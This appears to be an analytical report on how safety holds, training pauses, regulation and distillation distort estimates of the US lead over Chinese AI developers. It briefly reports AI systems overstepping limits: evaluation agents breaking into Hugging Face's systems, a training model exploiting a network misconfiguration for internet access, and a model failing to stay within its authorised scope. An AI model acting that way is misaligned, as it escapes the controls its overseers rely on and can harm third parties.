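State and European laws mostly require developers to produce documents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require quarterly summaries of internal use and a yearly review of the developer's safety framework. They also set deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these start from the incident and don't delay a release.

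| Rule or policy | What it requires | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Government review of covered closed models | Up to 30 days, if the developer takes part |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Evaluations, and safeguards to match the risk | No fixed period; release waits for the safeguards |
| Anthropic's June 2026 commitments | Government testing before broad release of some models | No fixed period |
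| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries, yearly review, incident reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of document, plus registration of developers | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A detailed report when a model goes on the market, incident reports | None |
| China's rules for public AI services | Security assessment and filing of algorithm details | No fixed period established |

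The Chinese security assessment that Commey describes could delay a release if the developer has to complete it before launch, but there is no duration to use in a calculation.

A report can take weeks to write, but the developer can write it while testing the model. The European rules may even give developers a slight reason to hold models longer, because the detailed report is due when the model goes on the market, so a developer can put it off by keeping the model in-house. How far the AI Act covers internal use is unsettled. Kwon and Casper think its provisions on putting a system into service for "own use" suggest that internal use is covered, while Pistillo treats the question as open.

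### Holding a finished model and pausing training

A safety decision can hold back a finished model or interrupt its training. Release dates alone don't show which happened, as with Z.ai's late GLM-5.5. Suppose the true lead is seven months and both developers normally hold finished models for one month before release, so the measured lead is also seven months. If the leader tests a finished model for an extra month, the measured lead falls to six months, but the true lead stays at seven, provided that the follower works independently. If the leader instead pauses training for a month, it reaches the same capability level a month later, and both the true and measured leads fall to six months. To estimate the true lead, an analyst should add the month back only in the first case.

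OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. In July, agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.

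On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of training and evaluation jobs to the new environments and was moving safety and alignment work first.

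By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released Astra that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks.

If the version of Astra that OpenAI tested in early August was already as capable as the released one, the company held the model for at least 25 days before releasing it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the two versions were equally capable, but the assumption is reasonable because some of the further training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes a model's behavior more than its capabilities. The 25 days can't all be attributed to testing, because OpenAI never said when it would otherwise have released the model.

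Astra's launch also held back some cyber abilities, much as Fable 5's did. At first, only a small group of testers got the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, but again only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Safeguards can affect test scores as well as release dates. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Outside tests of the public version could then underestimate Astra's ability, and correcting for holding periods would not fix that.

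OpenAI paused a second time after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The two pauses add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped, OpenAI would have lost just under one ECI point, at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. Some work continued, so the loss from these two pauses was probably smaller. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so any further loss would show up in later models.

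New safeguards can also slow development without stopping it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored inference (running the models). A developer that didn't do this monitoring could do more research with the same number of chips.

None of this necessarily reduced the American lead. A pause at OpenAI affects the comparison with China only at capability levels that OpenAI would have been the first American lab to reach.

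OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September report by Reuters citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirms that the company held the model back.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its conduct, not its ability, so by the definition of a capability date, OpenAI already had a working model at that level. The delay therefore counts as a hold, even if OpenAI has to retrain the model before selling it. If a follower releases an equally capable model before any American lab does, the follower will appear to have reached that level first. Without a published capability score, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what level Astra reached.

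The distinction between holding a finished model and pausing development is also less clear when the developer can't use the model. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30-day government review, but doesn't make clear whether they work for the government or the company. If it means the company's researchers, a leader that relies on its best model to help build the next one would lose some of that help for a month, so the review would slow its development as well as its releases.

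### A suspension after release

Fable 5's suspension began after Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, so it wasn't a release delay. Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the duration to two weeks.

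The release date remains 9 June, so the suspension adds nothing to the holding period. An analyst who mistakenly used the July date would overstate Anthropic's hold by 22 days and shorten the measured lead by the same amount. In a daily comparison that counts only models still on sale, the gap would shrink when Fable 5 was withdrawn and grow when it returned, even if neither company's capabilities had changed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out while the administration was still debating how to bring Fable 5 back, so such a comparison would have set it against Opus 4.8, then the best model Anthropic could still sell. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes GLM-5.2 as matching the agentic abilities of models like Opus 4.8.

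The episode also shows that a delay may have little to do with a model's measured danger. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new frontier releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests are right, the two countries' models were treated very differently despite posing the same demonstrated risk.

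The government's worries delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small set of approved customers. This restriction counts as part of the holding period because it came before general release, unlike Fable 5's suspension, which came after.

### Days, weeks or months of testing

Interconnects' claim that American labs spend months testing finished models fits poorly with the record for 2025, when METR had one to four weeks with GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. The companies will have tested the models themselves for longer, but if an outside tester received a model a week before launch, waiting for that tester probably did not delay the release by months.

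GPT-4 is the best candidate for a model that went through months of testing, though OpenAI may have spent part of that half-year improving it. Anthropic says outside groups and its own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. That total measures effort, not elapsed time, since fifty people working 40 hours a week would put in 2,000 hours every week. Anthropic also moved staff between teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. A company can do more safety work this way without a much longer delay.

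A few weeks is a better guess than several months for how long testing delayed ordinary releases in 2025, and testing may not have delayed some models at all. The delay was probably longer for the strongest models of 2026. Six weeks passed before Anthropic offered Mythos Preview even to partners, and OpenAI says safeguards delayed Astra. scaling01's guess that American testing adds a month to the gap with China is reasonable for models like these, though it could easily be off by several weeks in either direction.

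### Delays in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 GovAI study, is the largest count of AI release delays, but it compares regions rather than developers. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each model, it compares availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

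Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study counts 68 cases, which fits those percentages if a model affected in both places counts twice. It tentatively attributes 56 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the remaining three are unexplained.

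These regional launch delays don't affect the measured lead unless an analyst dates models by their European launch. A model that Americans can use in March and Europeans in May has a release date in March. The worst case for a leading model was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late while the model had the top score on the ECI. European developers could still use it through the API from the same day as Americans.

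The study found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. It doesn't show that safety testing delays models, and it found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, it is a limited test of the Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years and weren't yet enforceable. Euronews (2026) attributed the whole 11% to data protection rules, which goes further than the study does.

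Companies' motives are also hard to judge from public sources, because a company that misses a launch has reason to blame the regulator. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying products to make a political point. If they are right, some of the 56 cases were partly voluntary. The study found no delayed European launches of publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier.

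### Commercial reasons to wait

Developers may also postpone a launch for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of the chips needed to serve customers. The GovAI study found some regional cases of this, but none of the accounts of Astra, Mythos Preview or Fable 5 cites a lack of chips as the reason for a late first release. Companies can also ration a model instead of delaying it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and charged for it separately after that. This suggests that the model was expensive to run, but Anthropic launched it anyway.

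Product timing can shorten or lengthen release delays. Bove describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to list their shares, which gives both a reason to show off new models quickly. The race also gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with a government that can switch its models off. When Anthropic gives officials early access to its next model, it may be motivated by both safety and its share sale, and the resulting delay can't be split neatly between them.

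Fear of copying is even harder to separate from safety concerns, because limiting a model to a few customers protects against both hackers and copiers. OpenAI reports growing misuse of its models, including by groups trying to distil them, but it hasn't given this as a reason for limiting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. A developer that held a model back mainly for fear of copying could publicly cite only the risk from hackers without saying anything false.

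Safety concerns were probably the main cause of the long holds by American companies in 2026, since the companies explained those decisions in detail and accepted lost sales. Commercial causes may matter just as much for routine upgrades, but nobody has measured the effect of either.

### Would one rule for everyone equalise the delays?

Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, but equal rules don't necessarily produce equal delays. Without any rule, the leader might hold a model for 60 days and the follower for five.

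| Rule | Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 5 days | 55 days |
| Every model waits at least 30 days from its capability date | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Every model waits at least 60 days from its capability date | 60 days | 60 days | 0 days |
| A 30-day review of every model once it is ready to launch | 90 days | 35 days | 55 days |
| The same review for the leader only | 90 days | 5 days | 85 days |

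A minimum wait before release narrows the difference between two developers' delays because the more careful one can finish its tests during the wait. A review at the end of the process adds the same month to both delays, so it leaves the measured lead as distorted as before.

The American framework is closest to the last row. It covers only closed models, and the government has encouraged companies to submit them as close to release as possible. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs fear it will favour the closed models of a few dominant firms. But the exemption spares open-weight developers any delay the framework causes. A source familiar with the discussions says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that." If American leaders used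 the full 30 days and Chinese followers did not change their release delays, the measured lead would fall by a month, or a little over one ECI point, with no change in the true lead.

The framework could affect closed American labs more equally. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed to government tests of unreleased models by May 2026. But the framework covers "state-of-the-art" models without clearly defining the term. If it means the best model at the time, the first lab to reach a capability level faces the review, while a rival that reaches the same level six months later may not, because better models exist by then. The rule would then delay leaders more than followers even if everyone obeyed it. A fixed threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level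 would apply to both, although the follower might get through faster by using safeguards that the leader had to invent.

Measuring a minimum wait from the capability date would also require knowing that date. Kwon and Casper find that regulators can't independently establish which models a company has in-house or what those models can do. A regulator could instead measure the wait from the date the developer submits the model, but the developer would still decide how long to keep the model before submitting it.

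## Apparent catching up and falling behind when delays change

Holding periods change over time, so the measured lead can shrink or grow even if the true lead stays the same. Applying the formula for the measured lead at two different times and subtracting gives:

change in measured lead = change in true lead + change in follower's hold − change in leader's hold

Suppose neither developer speeds up or slows down, so the true lead stays at seven months, and the follower always holds its models for one month before release. While the leader also holds its models for one month, the measured lead is seven months. If the leader starts holding them for four months, the measured lead falls to four months and the follower seems to have gained three. When the leader releases its backlog and returns to one-month holds, the measured lead goes back to seven months and the follower seems to fall behind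 again.

A change in how long the leader holds its models before release affects the gap in points much sooner than the lead in months. Suppose the leader applies the longer hold to every model it finishes from 1 January. It releases its last model under the old policy at the end of January and its next one on 1 May. The follower keeps releasing better models in the meantime and narrows the gap by about 3.5 points, at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. But the lead in months is how much earlier the leader released a model at the follower's current level. The follower won't release a model at the leader's January level until 1 September, so the lead in months stays at seven until then and drops to four.

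If American developers started holding back their best models in the spring of 2026, Chinese models should first have gained in points and rank. The measured American lead in months should have shrunk quickly only on tests where Chinese models were already close to the public frontier.

### Kimi K3 and the July estimates

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios wrote that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the gap was six to eight months. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 57 and calls the model comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

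scaling01 estimated the gap by finding the American models just above and just below K3 and counting back to their releases. On the Artificial Analysis index these were Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, and Opus 4.8, released 49 days before, so the gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in February and March, so the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 also fitted a smooth line to each country's best models over time. The lines were 2.9 months apart on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months apart on the ECI.

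The two indexes weight skills differently. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand, and scaling01 calculates that agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) had shifted the index towards agentic work only a month before K3 came out. K3 was strong at agentic work and weak at mathematics. The Decoder reports that it came first in a ranking of front-end coding but solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level problems on which some American models scored close to 90%. Moonshot's launch results covered 35 benchmarks, 24 of them tests of vision or agentic work. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

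The release dates and the Artificial Analysis scores are measurements. The ECI figure is less certain because scaling01 calculated K3's score before an official one was available. The first estimate, 158.3, came from a straight line fitted between the ECI and ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), which removes the upper limit of 100 on the Artificial Analysis score *s*. When Epoch AI published some early test results, scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's and got 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The two estimates differ by 2.8 points, or about 2.4 months of frontier progress. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months understates this uncertainty because it reflects only the choice between two neighbouring American models.

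scaling01's forward-looking gap is a forecast. If their trends continue, Moonshot will match Claude Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai will do so on 31 December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the restricted preview began. Yet the trend line for China as a whole doesn't reach that level until March 2027. A country can't reach a level later than its own best lab, so these projections can't all be right, and the forecast can move by more than two months depending on which models the line goes through.

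The explanation scaling01 finds most likely is that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain, but this is conjecture. scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had finished training, and thought nobody would be talking about catching up if those models had been on sale. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports a similar argument from Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, who said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many unreleased models. Like scaling01, he was judging American labs from the outside.

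Later events support this only in part. OpenAI paused some of GPT-6 Astra's training later in the summer, which means it was still training parts of the model after K3 came out. The new models were also a modest step up on the Artificial Analysis index, not the "entirely different beasts" scaling01 had expected. In September, Fable 5.1 and Astra both scored 53 points, against 50 for Fable 5 and 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the index.

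### Recalculating the lead with earlier dates

Mythos Preview is a better test of the argument, because Anthropic's staff certainly had a version of it months before K3 appeared. The table shows how far K3 trailed on its release day under three assumptions about when an American developer first had a better model. The last column subtracts one month, the working guess for how long Chinese developers hold a model before release, because Moonshot may have held K3 too.

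| When an American developer first had a model better than K3 | Gap on the Artificial Analysis index | Gap on the ECI | True lead if Moonshot held K3 for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day such a model went on general release (9 June on Artificial Analysis, 5 March on the ECI) | 1.2 months | 4.4 months | 0.2 or 3.4 months |
| By 7 April, when the Mythos Preview restricted preview began | 3.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.3 or 3.4 months |
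| By 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got an early version | 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 3.7 months on both |

On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos Preview could hide up to three and a half months of the American lead. On the ECI it hides only nine days, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro soon after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The ECI gap would be larger if OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Pro in-house before 24 February, but probably no more than 5.3 months, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and is unlikely to have done so with a better model ready.

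The last row depends on the February version of Mythos Preview being better than K3. That is likely on the ECI, where scaling01 puts the finished model more than five points ahead, but less clear on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, beat K3 by only 1574 to 1543 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of office work. A slightly weaker early version of Mythos Preview might have scored below K3.

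Holding periods are therefore a good explanation for the very short gap of 1.2 months, but they do little to explain the ECI gap, which needs less explaining because it had barely changed. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind in April, counting from Gemini 3 Pro, and K3 was 4.4 months behind in July by the same rule, so the measured lead had shrunk by 20 days.

Even those 20 days may not mean that Chinese developers were catching up. OpenAI may have held GPT-5.4 Pro before release for longer than Google held Gemini 3 Pro, or Moonshot may have released K3 after a shorter delay than K2.6. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that K3's unofficial ECI score lies exactly on the Chinese trend line, which also suggests that Moonshot kept to the usual pace.

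### Did Chinese developers speed up?

Other data are better evidence of real Chinese gains. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the US and China at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. K3 can't have caused that fall because it wasn't out yet. ChinaTechNews credits Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding. However, US export controls kept Fable 5 off sale for most of June, which may explain some of the fall if Bloomberg Intelligence counted only models that customers could use.

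scaling01 finds that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones there in late 2027. Part of the reason could be that scores near the top of a bounded scale are harder to raise, but the Chinese labs still improved faster after scaling01 corrected for this. On the ECI, the trend lines never cross.

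Chinese labs most likely made real progress in the skills that the Artificial Analysis index weights most heavily, and much less in others. scaling01 suggests several reasons, including distillation, tuning to well-known tests, and the fact that following is easier than leading. The comparison may also overstate China's progress, because it follows the two labs that improved fastest and leaves out those whose strategies failed.

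### From third place to "nine months behind"

The Korea Times reported that K3 had dropped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The fall looks steeper than it was because the index ranks models, and one developer can take several places. In a ranking of developers, Moonshot, K3's developer, went from third to fifth. Artificial Analysis (2026) still placed Moonshot ahead of Google in early September.

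Artificial Analysis had put off revisions to its index to keep scores stable while companies launched major models. It then revised the index twice in early September, just as Fable 5.1 and Astra came out, so new models and new tests affected the ranking at almost the same time.

K3 fell in the ranking mainly because of new American models rather than the revisions. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63, six points above K3's July score. By the second September revision, Opus 5 had fallen to 51, although Anthropic hadn't changed the model. K3 scored between 42 and 47 on that version, judging by the models ranked above and below it, which put it four to nine points behind Opus 5. The revisions therefore lowered both scores a lot without clearly moving K3 further from Opus 5.

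The next revision, on 27 October, had a much larger effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of the index that rests on private questions or answers to 60%, up from 45% in September and 20% in July. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from three points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 34% on a new test of scientific research tasks, against Astra's 63%. Moonshot hadn't yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best model that people could download scored 32 on the index, 26 points behind the leader.

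By late November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 18 points. The gap had been three points before the October revision and 12 after it. If those two figures compare the same models, new tests account for nine points of the 15-point increase and later releases for six.

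The nine points suggest that the earlier index understated the gap, at least for the skills that the new tests cover. They are not evidence that Chinese developers fell behind during the autumn, because they come from a change in the tests. Only the six points could reflect a change in the actual lead, and some of those may come from American models that had been ready for months.

That month Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and says the gap could grow to nine if limits on distillation slow Chinese developers further. It gives no calculation for the nine months. The figure is a conditional guess and shouldn't be compared with scaling01's July figures as a second measurement of the lead.

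Other estimates from the end of the year are lower. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk uses a gap of six to seven months before correcting for release delays. Both are close to the ECI trend gap of 6.1 months in July and to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven. These broader measures show little of the loss and recovery of the American lead.

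Some observers thought China was still gaining in October. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the lag at two to three months. A percentage gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. A 3% gap is one month if the leader gains 3% a month, but a year on an old test where the leader gains 3% a year. Percentages also differ between sources. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was several times larger.

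### Uneven releases, chips and distillation

Release timing could produce a nine-month gap without any change in holding periods or research speed. K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI on 16 July. If no Chinese developer had released a better model afterwards, the gap would have reached 8.7 months by 26 November.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. If each of these models came out 4.4 months behind and Moonshot released nothing better in between, its lag would grow from 4.4 to 10.4 months before each new release and average 7.4. The lag varies less for China as a whole because other Chinese developers also release models. But journalists write about the gap most when a strong Chinese model has just come out, which is when the gap is smallest. This may be one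 reason why people keep hearing that China is catching up. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the claim persists even though general benchmarks have consistently put China months behind.

Tighter chip limits are a poor explanation for the autumn gap. The US rule on renting chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, more than three weeks after the revised index showed a 12-point gap. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already renting out such chips have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The rule may matter more later, because Moonshot expects 12 months or more between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. With a 12-month interval and the same 4.4-month lag at each release, its average lag would rise from 7.4 to 10.4 months.

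Limits on distillation could have had an effect sooner. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that they affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models, while limits on computing power mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagships. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that American safeguards had already slowed the company, which had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, Moonshot reached new levels of capability later than it would have without the safeguards, and the true lead grew. Moonshot hasn't confirmed this and says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

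### How to tell the explanations apart

The possible causes would leave different traces in the data, although several could be at work together.

| Cause | Expected effect on the gap | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American developers hold models for longer | Points and ranks narrow first, then recover when the models come out | Dates on which Fable 5.1, Astra and K3 first worked |
| Chinese developers speed up | The lead in months shrinks on private as well as public tests, and new American releases don't restore it | The same private tests over several releases |
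| The index changes | The gap jumps on the day of the revision | Old and new models scored on one version |
| Releases come at uneven intervals | The gap narrows when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a day every day | Averages over a full release cycle |
| Chinese developers lose access to chips or distillation | The gap keeps growing as Chinese models finish later | Training dates for flagships and for smaller updates |

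Artificial Analysis could settle the question of its own revisions by running the July models on the October version.

The hold on Mythos Preview will affect the ECI lead more later. If Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's level on 23 December, as scaling01's trend line suggests, it will be 6.5 months behind the release of Fable 5 and 9.9 months behind the first internal use of Mythos Preview. The American lead will then have grown since K3 by about two months if measured from release dates, but by more than five if measured from the dates on which Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have had the models.

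## When followers learn from the leader's released models

Most of the examples so far have assumed that the leader's releases don't affect when a follower reaches each capability level. If the follower learns from the leader's released models, a longer hold delays the follower too, and the true lead grows.

### Distillation and looser imitation

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) explains that researchers originally trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. A rival using a closed model through an app or API mostly gets text, so it trains its own model on prompts and answers instead. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, a teacher can also supply step-by-step reasoning,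 remove errors from training data, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading can require a strong teacher, for instance to judge whether a student has correctly converted a whole codebase to another programming language.

Looser imitation needs much less access. A rival can copy what a product visibly does, or learn that an approach works and assign its own researchers to it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1.

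A follower can't distill the leader's model until it can use that model, but it can begin looser imitation once the model is announced. OpenAI announced o3 in December, four months before releasing it. Rivals could learn from the announcement that the approach still had room to improve, but they couldn't train on o3's answers until April.

### If the follower depends on the release

Suppose a follower always reaches a level *d* months after the leader releases a model at that level. The follower's capability date is then the leader's capability date plus the leader's holding period plus *d*. The follower releases its model after its own holding period, so:

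true lead = *d* + leader's holding period

measured lead = *d* + follower's holding period

The leader's holding period doesn't affect the measured lead, but it does add to the true lead. Suppose *d* is five months and the follower holds its model for one. If the leader's hold rises from one month to four, the measured lead stays at six months while the true lead rises from six months to nine. With an independent follower, the same change would leave the true lead at six months and cut the measured lead to three.

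The usual correction still works. Adding the leader's four-month delay to the measured six-month lead and subtracting the follower's one-month delay gives 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 months. However, three of those nine months exist only because the leader held its model longer. If the leader had released three months earlier, it would have been only six months ahead.

Dependence also changes how much of its lead a developer loses by pausing training. If the leader finishes a model a month late and holds it for the usual time before releasing it, a dependent follower also finishes a month late, and the true lead stays the same. An independent follower would gain a month on the leader. This matters for Amodei's rule about how far the US can slow down, because the more China depends on American releases, the less of its lead the US would lose.

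US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), which quotes him as saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us." The second claim would follow from the first only if Chinese developers had no other way to make progress.

### If the follower can also get there alone

A follower with its own research programme will reach the level eventually, whatever the leader does. Suppose it would take ten months from the leader's capability date working alone, or five months from the leader's release by copying, and it arrives by whichever route is faster:

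true lead = the smaller of 10 months and (leader's holding period + 5 months)

The follower again holds its model for one month.

| Leader's holding period | True lead | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | −1 month |

Each month the leader holds its model, up to five months, adds a month to the true lead without changing the measured lead. After five months, the follower no longer needs the release, so each extra month shortens the measured lead without changing the true lead. If the leader holds its model for a year, the follower releases first. A measured lead of six months is therefore consistent with any true lead from five months, if the leader releases at once, to ten months, if it holds the model for five.

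Copying probably speeds up a follower's own work more than it replaces it. For example, a follower might need 11 months alone but work twice as fast once the leader's model is out. If the leader holds the model for one month, the follower needs 1 + 10/2 = 6 months. If the leader holds it for four months, the follower needs 4 + 7/2 = 7.5 months. The longer hold raises the true lead from 6 months to 7.5 but lowers the measured lead from 6 months to 4.5.

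If there are several leaders, a follower can start copying when any of them releases a model at the level in question. For instance, if GPT-5.5 Pro is as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restrictions kept followers from learning from a model at that general level for about two months at most, until they could use OpenAI's model. But a follower that trains on Claude Fable 5's answers can learn its general skills without getting Mythos-level answers about hacking, because Fable 5 sends most hacking requests to an older model.

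### The accusations and the denials

In a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese labs: about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

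The MiniMax case is the most informative about timing. Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched it to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the activity, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently wanted to learn from the newest model at once, so a later release would have made it wait for that model's answers.

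The US government made the accusation official in April, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, that blamed foreign entities based mainly in China (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). In July, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They dated the practice to "at least late 2024" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, AP reports.

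China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That defense doesn't settle whether the four companies used it. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, and the companies didn't immediately respond to AP.

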